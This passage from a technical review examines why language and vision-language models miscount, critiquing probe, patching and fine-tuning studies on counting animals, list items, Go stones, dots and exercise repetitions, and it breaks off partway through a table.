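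The better argument for misalignment, that some directions do line up with the output, is inconclusive. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, compared with 0.035 for the count in the same test. But the model was about to write something other than a number, so one would expect this difference even if nothing were wrong with the count.

The cosine is also a weak indicator of how well the model counts. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting questions, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5% and the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028. The rise in the cosine fits the misalignment account, but accuracy roughly doubled with a final cosine that Garcia elsewhere treats as a sign of failure.

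Part of the problem is that a probe's direction may differ from the direction in which the activity moves. If one more animal changes h by δ, the logit for digit k changes by e_k · δ, regardless of a. Garcia also estimated the count direction from differences between average activity at different counts, which is closer to δ. This estimate had an average cosine of 0.038, about three times the random average of 0.013.

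Comparing the probe with one digit row at a time can also hide an alignment, because only the differences between rows decide which digit scores highest. In a related task, where Qwen3-8B had to find the largest number in a passage, the probe's cosines with individual digit rows averaged only 0.019. But its cosine with an axis that orders the digit rows from low to high was 0.088, more than five standard deviations from zero.

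The main probes read the average activity over all mentions of the animal, while the output weights read only the last token. No single position contains that average, and someone has to find the mentions before computing it. But a separate probe at the last token was nearly as accurate, with an R² of 0.993 in layer 2, so the count does reach that position in some form.

For a fair comparison, the probe and the output weights should read the same vector. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, did this for two vision-language models that counted 1 to 20 repeated movements in videos. On artificial clips, the models' answers were off by about 7.8 on average and the probe's by 0.6. Both readouts are linear, so the output weights could have used whatever the probe used. However, every artificial clip lasted four seconds, so the number of repetitions was proportional to their speed, and the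 probe may have read the speed rather than the count. On real exercise videos, the probe's advantage was smaller. Its average error was 3.1, against 7.9 for the model's own answers, with one model and 2.5 against 3.9 with the other.

The six open models Dai and Fan tested show the same separation between probe and output, even on lists short enough for them to count correctly. Changing the count along the probe's direction at the last token hardly ever changed the answer. Replacing the whole final vector at that token with one from another list switched the first token of the answer in all 20 trials for each model. In five of the six models, copying only the part of the vector that lies along the output rows for numbers was enough. That follows largely from how logits work, but the same part also carried the answer when the models copied a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short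 list, and it formed at a similar depth, late in the network.

In models that count correctly, later layers convert the count into a general code for the number to be written, and the output weights use that code. A model can therefore count well even if its output weights don't use the direction in which a probe finds the count. When counting fails, a faulty conversion is a more plausible cause than the angle between the probe's direction and the output weights' rows for digits.

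### Whether attention training uncovers a count or teaches one

Garcia's more successful repair used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a trainable correction,

W + BA,

where A and B are narrow matrices, here of rank 16. Garcia applied it to the attention weights that form queries and values in all 36 layers. This adds 7.67 million trainable weights, 208 times as many as the nine output rows. The 83.1% in free generation is the average of five runs, from 71.5% to 89.0%, that mixed animal counting with letter counting and addition. Three runs on animals alone averaged 96%.

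Garcia interprets this as correcting the route that carries an existing count to the output. The evidence is that the count direction in layer 2 stayed as far from the digit rows as before, while the right digit's median rank among all tokens rose from about 56,000th to first. But the model could still have learned to count. The cosine between the count direction and the digit rows was at chance before and after training, which reveals little about what changed, and the rank largely depends on whether the model is about to write a digit.

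The count in the last layer was also more precise after the training. The probe's R² rose from 0.974 to 0.998, which for counts from 1 to 9 cuts the typical error from about 0.42 animals to 0.12. With errors of 0.42, rounding the probe's reading to the nearest whole number would give the right count about 77% of the time. The last layer's count was therefore somewhat imprecise before the training. Better routing would not have sharpened it unless the training also preserved the more exact count from earlier layers.

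Results from training different parts of the model weigh against the routing explanation. In single runs, adapting only the MLP blocks gave 96.0% in free generation, while adapting the query and value weights gave 63.5%, far below the main runs. Because MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, their success suggests that the existing attention already brought the count, or its ingredients, to the last token, and that the model lacked a step to turn it into a digit. This is not certain, because changing the MLP blocks at earlier positions also changes what attention picks up there. In the MLP version, the right digit ranked only 3,384th at the end of the prompt, so the model presumably wrote some other token first. Garcia prefers the attention repair because it ranked the right digit higher, but a model can write another token first and still count correctly.

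Accuracy after training cannot settle whether the ability was there before. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs as it learns:

EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the final model on new examples].

In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A model that only needs a hint should improve within a few examples and absorb few bits, while one that has to learn the task should absorb many more. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer's format also produces a burst of information at the start. For example, Qwen3-8B gives all digits together a probability of 1.5%, so its loss on the first example includes at least 6 bits for the answer being a digit, and about 3 more for which of the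 nine digits it is. Much of the early gain could therefore come from learning to reply with a number.

Other work suggests that a very small change can bring out an ability a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits from a single example are often enough to bring out much of such an ability. An adapter with 7.67 million weights is far larger than this requires, so it could teach the model a new ability, although a large adapter may use only a little of its capacity.

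A control would help more than a smaller adapter. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps, divides the result by what training all of them achieves, and repeats the measurement on similar models that should lack the behaviour. For counting, one could give the same adapter to a model in which probes find no count. If that model learned just as fast, quick learning would not be evidence of a hidden ability. Garcia ran no such comparison for the attention training, so the weaker repair, training new output rows, is better evidence that the count was already present, because it cannot change h.

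### Error patterns in seven models

A fault shared by all language models would be easier to repair than one that differs from model to model. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, with 20 lists for each combination of length, from 3 to 15, and kind of item. The five kinds ranged from common English words to random strings of letters and digits. The table compares the models' mistakes. The fourth column shows accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at lengths 11, 13 and 15, over all five kinds of item.

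| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even minus odd lengths | Most frequent wrong answers, common words | Probe right when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | +36 points | 12, 13, 8 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 | 12, 14, 8 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 | 13, 14, 15 | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | +39 | 12, 6, 8 | 93% |
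| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 | 10, 11, 12 | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 | 11, 8, 9 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 | 11, 10, 12 | 96% |

When a list has an odd length, several models tend to answer with a nearby even number. OLMo often answers with one of a few mid-range numbers, and Llama undercounts. These errors are distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers identified the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. A model family doesn't always show the same pattern, though. For longer lists, Gemma 2 9B tends to give the same mid-range number, so it is more accurate at some odd lengths than at the neighbouring even ones.

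The preference for even numbers predates instruction tuning. On common words, the base version of Qwen2.5 32B was 47 points more accurate at even lengths than at odd ones, and tuning widened the gap to 77. When OLMo's base version was wrong, it tended to answer 4, 5 or 6, and the later stages of training shifted its errors towards larger numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo's training text, but how often a number occurred there did not predict accuracy for lengths of 8 and above.

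All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though random strings take about four times as many tokens per item. This counts against the common explanation that models miscount because items are split into more tokens. However, random strings also differ more from one another, which may make them easier to keep apart and could hide some of the difficulty added by the extra tokens.

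These probes have the same list-length problem as the one for repeated apples. In a test of the model's answers alone, Ait Hou and colleagues partly separated the number of items from the number of words by including one two-word item, such as "new york". At even lengths, Qwen2.5 32B gave the number of items in 65–78% of cases and the number of words in at most 12.5%. Odd lengths don't show which it counted, because with 11 items the model's most common wrong answer, 12, is also the number of words.

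The probe can also read a different position from the one where the error occurs. Qwen and Gemma write numbers digit by digit, so for any list of 10 to 15 items the first token should be "1". The mistake usually comes with the second digit, but the probe reads the position before the first. When the researchers supplied the "1" for a list of 11, Qwen2.5 32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" a probability of 0.111. The logit lens at this second step showed the right digit ahead in the middle layers and the wrong one ahead at the end, so the right answer lost its lead, which the letter-counting study had not shown.

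### Rescaling a late layer

If a late MLP block writes the wrong number, reversing its contribution might restore the right one. To test this, Ait Hou and colleagues took the lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words that a model had miscounted and multiplied the output of one late block at a time by −0.5. To avoid overestimating how well the method works, they chose the best block on a random half of the failures, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. This precaution mattered because an early trial on eight failures had suggested a success rate of about 69% in Gemma.

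| Model | Failures tested | Corrected by the chosen block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 102 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 103 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% |

Even in Qwen this repair works poorly, because it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Scaling the block by other amounts raised accuracy at even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it at odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%, which worsened the original bias. The block evidently influences which number the model writes, but changing its strength mostly replaces some errors with others.

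Gemma makes the same kind of mistake as Qwen, but the same change hardly helps it. Different parts of the two models may produce the error, or several blocks may contribute in Gemma, in which case changing one at a time would miss them. The method corrected 28% of failures in Mistral Small 24B, a larger share than in either Qwen model. Ait Hou and colleagues had predicted that it would do almost nothing there, because they suspected that it works best where a model's wrong answers cluster on a few numbers, and Mistral's are more scattered.

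Another fix, adding the difference between the average activity for the right count and for the wrong answer, corrected 28–43% of failures in the three models. But you have to know the right answer to compute the correction, and a similar change to Gemma's activity on lists it had counted correctly reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 35%.

The repair that did transfer was a change to the prompt that left the weights alone. When Ait Hou and colleagues told the models to list the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were right on 97–100% of lists with 10 to 15 items. As with the scattered records that Shan and colleagues studied, writing out the items gives the model a new text to work from. The model may count the items again in that text, or copy the last number if it has numbered them, so its success does not show whether it ever held a readable internal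 count of the original list.

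## From image to number word: where vision-language models lose the count

A vision-language model has to find the objects in a picture before it can count them, whereas each item in a list has its own token. Its image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the question. A wrong answer could arise because the encoder fails to separate the objects, because the model doesn't add them up, or because later layers turn a correct total into the wrong numeral.

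Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate these causes in a small model whose training they fully controlled. They conclude that the model represents the objects and how many there are, but cannot produce the correct number word. The evidence that it represents the objects is strong, but the evidence that it represents an exact total is much weaker.

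### Counting stones on a Go board

The images show Go boards of 19 by 19 points with black and white stones, and the model has to count the black ones. Each stone fills exactly one patch, so a board produces 361 patch vectors. The number of white stones varies, so the model can't infer the count from the total area covered by stones.

The language part of the model first learned to count up to 99 occurrences of a particular letter in strings of 361 characters. The whole model then learned to count up to 49 stones on a board, while still training on text with counts up to 99. It could therefore count 50 to 99 letters and write the numeral, but its training had included no boards with that many stones.

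Within this training range, the model made no errors on boards or text. Accuracy on boards fell to 0% once there were more than 49 stones, while accuracy on text stayed at 100% up to 99 and then collapsed too. Chang and Bisk's transformers also scored 0% above their training range, although they had learned the numerals, so the failure is not specific to images.

Pang and colleagues divide the task into three stages: seeing the objects as separate things, grasping their quantity and naming it. To test the first, they trained a linear probe to decide whether a single patch contains a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. They then added up its answers for the whole board:

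N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁),

where z_i is the encoder's vector for patch i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 if not. They call N_H the hidden number. It matched the true number on boards with up to 120 stones.

But the researchers, not the network, added up the probe's results for each patch. A patch with a stone in it looks much the same on a board with 40 stones as on one with 120, so a probe that works on one board should work on the other. The resulting count rules out a failure to detect the stones, but it does not show that any part of the model represents the total.

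The researchers also hid one to five stones from the model's attention on boards with up to 49. When they hid up to four stones, the answer fell by exactly that number in almost every case. When they hid five, it did so in about three quarters of cases. So the model does count from these patches. But it already counted these boards perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it adds up the stones on larger boards.

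Probes in the language decoder were 100% accurate on boards with 50 to 99 stones, and Pang and colleagues conclude that the last layer encodes the exact number. But these probes extend the same patch-by-patch method. They show that the decoder preserves information about each stone, which is unsurprising when it has only two layers. A better test would train a probe at the last position, where the model writes its answer, on boards with up to 49 stones and check whether it gives the right total for 75.

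### Matching a number without naming it

The evidence for the second stage is better, because the network had to carry out that stage itself. Pang and colleagues trained the model to say whether a board had as many stones as a string had letters. The training boards again had at most 49 stones. The model was right over 70% of the time through much of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50% for guessing, but fell to chance from 100 on.

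This accuracy does not require a precise count. If the model accepted every equal pair, and the unequal pairs were random numbers between 50 and 99, it would reach 70% even if it noticed only differences of 19 or more. The paper does not give the actual differences, but an estimate this coarse would be far too imprecise for naming the number of stones.

The model may not need a count for the matching task, because attention can easily compute proportions. A board has 361 patches, and each string in the first phase of training had 361 characters. If the strings in the matching task were also that long, the model could compare the share of black stones with the share of the target letter. The model was also trained specifically for this task, so a model trained only to name numbers might not represent the same quantity.

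On boards with more than 49 stones, the model mostly answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no number. Pang and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on memorised numbers. But the model writes numbers digit by digit, and when it learned to count stones, the only answer starting with 5 was 5 itself. For a board with 53 stones, it could therefore write the correct first digit and then stop. If the 5s come mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model has at least a rough count, and part of the failure is in turning that count into a written number.

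Pang and colleagues propose that the model represents numbers in images and numbers in text separately, so it cannot connect a new visual quantity to a numeral it knows. As evidence, they report that the attention heads needed for the two tasks had no overlap in 74% of cases. But the decoder has only four heads, according to the paper's appendix. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

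### A larger model on a smaller board

Pang and colleagues tested whether a widely used model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fails in the same way, using boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 black stones. They chose this model because other open models could not reliably count even ten. Its accuracy dropped once there were more than five stones and was close to zero by 15, although they prompted it to write down a count for each row first. Its accuracy on text stayed above 50%.

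The sum of the probe's readings was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probes remained over 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model. As before, this shows that the stones can be read from the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model has added them up. The researchers did not repeat the matching or masking experiments on Qwen.

Qwen's answers also scatter widely around the right one, rather than clustering on a few numbers as the small model's do, which suggests an imprecise count. A lack of practice with the numerals is an unlikely cause, because Qwen was trained on so many captioned pictures that some almost certainly showed eight objects and described them as eight. The small model's failure at 50 and Qwen's failure at eight may well have different causes.

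### Images that give the count away

When images are simple, even a probe that reads the total directly can mislead. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, a study of the attention heads involved in counting, object that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the vision-language model has processed the input. They give no experiment for this, but the reason is easy to see. If an image contains N shapes of area A on a blank background, the shapes cover an area of

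N × A.

Adding up pixels is a linear operation, so a linear probe can learn to convert the area the shapes cover into a number, even if neither the probe nor the model has counted them.

The objection is to *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025), which reported a readout failure, meaning that models encode the count but often write the wrong number. The models had to count one to nine coloured shapes on a black background. Five models that generate written answers averaged 61% accuracy, while linear probes on the last layer were almost perfect. Retraining only the output layer raised the average to 78%. On photographs, the same method raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

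Alghisi and colleagues could already read the count from the encoder's output in most of these models, which is consistent with the objection. PaliGemma 2 is an exception. A probe on its encoder's average output was right 51% of the time, compared with 99% after the decoder, so the decoder made the count much easier to read.

The probes may also have had an easier test than the retrained output layers. The 17,496 test images consist of 729 arrangements, each in 24 combinations of shape and colour. The researchers split them into training and test sets for the probes, but don't mention keeping all versions of an arrangement in the same set. If they didn't, a probe could have been tested on an arrangement from its training set in another colour. The output layers were trained on other shapes in other positions, so their 78% is a safer estimate of how much a linear readout can recover. The improvement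 from 61% to 78% still points to a partial readout failure.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test in which covered area is much less useful for counting. Models see two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and must count the blocks of each colour. People got every number right 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. The 16 models did not include the newest flagships.

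Qwen3.5-27B counted the blocks correctly in 3.0% of the objects, but a probe on the image vectors entering its language model did so in 65.0%. Fine-tuning the language model on 800 objects, without changing the encoder, raised its accuracy to 68.6%. The encoder therefore supplied enough information to count the blocks in most objects, but the original language model may have lacked a circuit to add them up. The probe and the fine-tuned model could both have learned to do this during training.

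The fine-tuned model still did not use its counts reliably. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images alone and 74.2% of the time when it also received its own counts as text. It seems to count when asked to, much as Qwen2.5 kept a running count of fruits only when the question came first.

### Probes for the truth, the answer and the error

A right answer that appears partway through the network and is then replaced by a wrong one would be better evidence of a readout failure. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such cases in images where the number of things shown differs from the familiar number. The researchers trained probes on the last position of the prompt at every layer and examined cases where a model answered with the familiar number. In 49.8% of these cases in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and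 62.5% in a 7-billion-parameter one, a probe in a middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half before the familiar number replaced it.

These cases are plausibly readout failures, because the information had reached the position where the model produces its answer. But the probes were small neural networks rather than linear models, so they could have done some of the computation themselves.

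El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained separate probes to predict the true count, the model's answer and whether that answer was wrong. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on images of one to nine shapes on a white background. Probes for the true count were most accurate in earlier layers than probes for the model's answer, which peaked near the final layer. The researchers infer that the models encode the right count well before they form an answer. Because the images are so simple, the objection from Che and colleagues applies here too.

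The error probes worked very well on the InternVL2 models. But models make more errors when there are more objects, so a probe can predict errors from how crowded an image is. El-Shangiti and colleagues accept this explanation for error probes on the image encoder. It could also explain at least part of the result in the language model, where the number of objects is easy to decode.

They also compared the directions used by the probe for the true count and the probe for the model's answer, and found little overlap. They do not report the overlap between two probes trained on the same target from different random starts, so it is hard to know how much to expect. On some of the image sets, the largest model was right over 90% of the time, so its two probes learned from nearly identical labels. Little overlap in those cases would suggest a poor measure rather than a misaligned count.

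To test whether the count direction affects the answer, they changed the activity x at the end of the prompt to

x + α × RMS(x) × (w_y − w_ŷ) / |w_y − w_ŷ|,

where w_y and w_ŷ are the probe's weights for the true count and for the model's original answer, α sets the strength of the change, and RMS(x) scales it to the size of the activity. In the smallest model, the only one they tested this way, accuracy on shapes of mixed kinds and colours rose from about 27% to 46%. Random directions did not help.

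However, the researchers need to know the true count to choose the direction. The experiment shows that pushing the activity towards a number can make the model output that number. This would work just as well on a model that had not encoded the number of objects. Even when pushed towards the correct count, the model was wrong more than half the time.

Their other method does not need the true count. When the error probe flags an answer, the researchers show the model its answer again, tell it that the answer is "definitely wrong" and ask for the correct count. The table gives results for the same mixed shapes. The last column gives the share of correctly flagged errors that the model then fixed, averaged over four kinds of error probe.

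| Model | Accuracy before | Asking again about every image | Asking again only when flagged | Flagged errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 23.5% | 31.8% | 9% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.8% | 27% |

InternVL2-4B gains 15.6 points, the most in the study, but asking it again about every image works equally well, so the error probe saves computation without improving accuracy further. For InternVL2-1B, the probe does improve accuracy, because asking again about every image makes some correct answers wrong.

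The gains are also weak evidence of a hidden count. Ruling out the wrong answer leaves eight numbers, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B did slightly worse than that on these images, so its improvement doesn't require a better count than the one it started with. The two models that corrected 27% did better than random guessing, but a model with a rough count could do this by switching to a neighbouring number.

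### Favoured numbers in video

The probes in Khoshnoodi and Bargal's study of repeated movements were also more accurate than the models' answers. On exercise videos with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general-purpose models was within one repetition of the correct count 22% of the time, compared with 66% for a program built for the task.

The models' answers cluster on a few numbers. Ten made up 13.7% of the answers and twelve 7.6%, although every true count from 1 to 20 was equally common. When the researchers compared only the words from "one" to "twenty", so that two-digit numbers were at no disadvantage, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to choose "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2-8B "eighteen", whatever the true count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal place the failure in the output, but a model with no usable count would also have to give some number, and it might default to the same ones.

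The models miscount partly because they see only some of the frames. Raising the number of frames per repetition from one to eight cut Cosmos-Reason2's average error on clips with 20 repetitions from 14.0 to 4.6. But even with eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL's error rose from 2.9 on clips with 5 repetitions to 7.9 on clips with 20.

The number of frames also raises a doubt about the probe's success on artificial clips. Both models received 16 frames per clip, which is less than one per repetition when a clip has more than 16 repetitions. Yet the probe on Qwen3-VL came within one of the right number for 93.5% of clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, so it cannot have relied on a tally of repetitions that the model saw one by one. More likely, it used the pattern across the 16 frames to detect the speed, which determines the number of repetitions because these clips are all equally long. Qwen3-VL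 may never have learned to infer the number this way, in which case it lacks a circuit for these clips rather than failing to report a count.

On the exercise videos, a probe on Cosmos-Reason2 was off by 2.9 repetitions after the first layer and 2.5 after the last, so most of the information it used was already present in the first layer's output. Longer clips give this model more frames and tend to contain more repetitions. But predicting the count from duration alone gave almost twice the probe's relative error, so the probe must also have used something about the movement itself.

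## Small and large sets: do vision-language models count as people do?

Vision-language models count a few objects more accurately than many, and several studies liken this to subitizing. A drop in accuracy as the number of objects grows cannot alone show that a model subitizes, because almost any counter makes fewer mistakes with three objects than with nine. This is true of an estimator that obeys Weber's law and of a program that occasionally overlooks an object.

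Experiments on people suggest three better tests. If a model counts as people do, its accuracy should be almost perfect up to about four and then drop abruptly, by more than Weber's law predicts. Above four, its errors should depend on ratio, so that it confuses 20 with 22 about as often as 10 with 11. A second task that competes for attention should also lower its accuracy on small sets, as Vetter and colleagues found in people. None of the studies below tried this last test, which is hard to adapt because it is unclear what would correspond to limited attention in a network whose attention heads all work in parallel.

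### One to ten dots

Che and colleagues showed three open models images of 1 to 10 black dots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in 76% of images, Qwen3-VL-8B in 73% and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B in 24%. The two Qwen models came within one of the right number in at least 95% of images. The researchers conclude that models, like people, judge small sets precisely and estimate larger ones.

A single process could produce these averages. Suppose a model's estimates have scalar variability with a w of 0.085, and the model rounds them to whole numbers. It would almost never miscount one or two dots, and it would be right 86% of the time for four and 44% for ten. Its average would be 73%, the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's. Che and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B with more dots, so we can check the same estimator at larger numbers.

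| Dots in the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Single estimator, w = 0.085 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 73% | 73% (fitted) |
| 11–20 | 35% | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10% | 18% |

The estimator comes close to the model for 11 to 20 dots. Beyond 20, the model does worse than the estimator, so its errors seem to grow faster than Weber's law would imply. These results show no sign of a special process for small sets, although averages over ten numbers could hide a break at four.

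Che and colleagues' main evidence for such a break is a plot of the model's internal activity made with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that near neighbours stay close together. Images with one, two, three or four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped.

A single logarithmic scale would produce much the same picture. The distance between n and n + 1 on that scale is

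ln((n + 1)/n),

which is 0.69 between 1 and 2, 0.22 between 4 and 5, and 0.11 between 9 and 10. If the noise on the scale has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1 and 2 are seven standard deviations apart, 4 and 5 just over two, and 9 and 10 about one. The clusters would be distinct at the small end and merge gradually, and the point where they start to touch would depend on the amount of noise. t-SNE can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because it preserves neighbourhoods but not distances.

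Every dot had the same radius, so the black area grew with the number of dots, and the clusters may reflect area rather than number. A better test would vary the size of the dots and measure distances in the original activity. A drop in separation between four and five would be evidence for a separate process if it were larger than the change in ratio explains.

### From the image to the answer

Che and colleagues provide stronger evidence about how the count reaches the answer. They made 100 pairs of images that had different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout, then copied activity from one image's run into the other's, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, copying the activity at all the image tokens reliably switched the answer until about layer 15, after which the effect fell sharply. Copying the activity at only the last position of the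 prompt, where the model produces its answer, then began to switch the answer and was most effective at layer 23. The information that determines the count therefore moves from the image tokens to the answer position in layers 15 to 22. With the logit lens, the right number first appears among the ten most probable tokens between layers 19 and 26, and ranks first by layers 27 and 28. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed a similar shift.

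Copying every image token in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the picture, so that result does not show that the image tokens hold a total. Another experiment better indicates when a total forms. Che and colleagues averaged the activity over only the tokens that contained objects, so that the average did not simply grow with the covered area, and trained a small neural network to predict the count from this average. The network's accuracy was low in the early layers and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. The count became readable from the objects' patches at about the stage where copying the patches stopped changing the answer, as in the vision transformer that counts to ten.

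The researchers also copied the output of one attention head at a time. Of the 784 heads, 43 had an effect above their threshold. Some of these, mostly in layers 16 to 22, attend mainly to the image. The three most important heads are in layer 26 and attend mainly to text. When Che and colleagues converted each head's output into words, the top-ranked word for one of these three was the right number 77% of the time. This suggests that some heads collect information from the image and later ones help turn it into a numeral.

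The figure of 43 depends on the threshold, and copying one head at a time can miss heads whose function is duplicated by others. The analysis also pooled small and large numbers. Finding that different heads matter for two dots than for nine would be much stronger evidence of a separate process for small sets than the cluster plot is.

Che and colleagues then used the circuit to improve counting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 8,000 simple images of dots and polygons, rewarded attention to the objects, and sharpened the attention of the important heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic computer-generated pictures and from 58.8% to 64.2% on photographs, an average gain of 8.36 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images accounted for 4.6 of those points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on knowing the circuit. On another set of photographs, the full method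 gained only 1.6 points.

### Size, spacing and numbers up to 100

A model could judge number by area, so a good test has to separate the two. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 10,800 images of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. Seven open models chose the number from 12 options. Accuracy ranged from 16% for InternVL3-1B to 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 8% for guessing.

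In the standard images, all objects were the same size. In a second condition, the objects shrank as their number grew, so their total area stayed constant. In a third, the perimeter around the group stayed roughly constant. The four stronger models averaged 78% on the standard images, 79% with constant area and 78% with a constant perimeter, so their counts evidently do not depend on total area or on how far the objects spread. The three weaker models improved from 20% to 32% with constant area, perhaps because the objects in small sets were much larger and easier to see.

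The numbers also allow a test of Weber's law. From 5 upwards, the options were 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100, so each was about 1.4 to 1.6 times the one before. If errors depended only on ratio, accuracy would be roughly constant across these options. The table compares the stronger models with an estimator that chooses the nearest option and has a w of 0.086, the value that matches their accuracy on one to four objects.

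| Objects shown | Four stronger models | Single estimator, w = 0.086 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 95% | 95% (fitted) |
| 5, 7, 11, 18 | 86% | 95% |
| 29, 46, 74, 100 | 52% | 97% |

A single Weber fraction cannot explain these results, just as it could not explain people's results in the experiment by Revkin and colleagues. But the models also differ from people. If they subitized up to four and estimated beyond that, their accuracy should drop once and then level off. Instead, it kept falling as sets grew, and all the models underestimated sets of more than 50. Resolution may be part of the cause, because some of the models shrink the picture to less than half its original width before processing it.

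Fu and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the number at every stage from the image encoder to the answer. The probes could read the number early in the encoder in both strong and weak models, but in the weaker models it became hard to read in the late layers of the language model. The researchers infer that the models differ mainly in how they turn the count into an answer.

However, the probes were trained on images of same-sized dots, using activity averaged over all patches, so they may have picked up total area instead of number. Testing them on the images with constant area would show which quantity they measure. Area does not easily explain why the signal faded only in the weaker models, but those models also differ from the stronger ones in size, encoder and training.

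The models' representations of numerals do not explain the gap well either. In the stronger models, numerals from 1 to 100 lay close to a logarithmic scale, with an average R² of 0.95, but the R² was 0.84 for InternVL3-1B, the least accurate of the seven models.

### One-by-one attention

Budny and colleagues propose that vision-language models fail on larger sets because they cannot attend to the objects one at a time, as people do when they count. A model usually does not inspect a picture part by part, even though it can write word by word.

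The test used 3,200 images of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all one colour or all different colours. The direct and step-by-step columns give averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The last column covers newer models trained to reason (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4).

| Shapes | People | Direct answer | Step by step | Reasoning models |
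|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 99% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Separate, different colours | 99% | 91% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Overlapping, one colour | 70% | 44% | 41% | 44% |
| Overlapping, different colours | 72% | 62% | 61% | 72% |

Budny and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst where people took longest, with a correlation of −0.97, apparently calculated over the eight set sizes. As the number of shapes rises, people take longer and models make more mistakes, so the two would correlate strongly whatever caused the mistakes, including imprecise estimation.

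Giving the shapes different colours raised the models' accuracy on overlapping shapes by 18 points but people's by only 2. Budny and colleagues suggest that the model can use the colours as names and go through the shapes in words. In that case, writing out the steps should have raised accuracy on overlapping shapes of different colours, but it did not. Colour may instead help the image encoder find the edges where one shape covers another. The naming explanation fits better for separate shapes, because writing out the steps did help there, and the reasoning models were almost perfect when every shape had its own colour. Language models similarly counted distinct records in a text more accurately than identical letters.

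People still counted eight overlapping shapes of one colour correctly 74% of the time, compared with 10% for the four models answering directly. Tools to crop and rotate the image brought o3's accuracy to 100% with eight separate shapes but did not help with the overlapping ones (10%). Cropping lets a model inspect objects one at a time, but it cannot separate two shapes that overlap. Models therefore seem to have at least two problems: they do not reliably go through the objects in turn, and they cannot always tell where one object ends and another begins.

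### Giving models a way to point

Children learning to count often touch each object as they say a number. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine models do something similar. A model could give coordinates, and a program would draw numbered tags there. After seeing the tags, the model could add more or answer. The program could not recognise objects, so the model had to find them itself.

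Before adding this aid, the researchers measured how many dots each model could count. They smoothed each accuracy curve so that it never rises, then reported the largest number of dots at which accuracy is still at least 80%. The table gives this range for six of the models, along with their accuracy on photographs.

| Model | Range on dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
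|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
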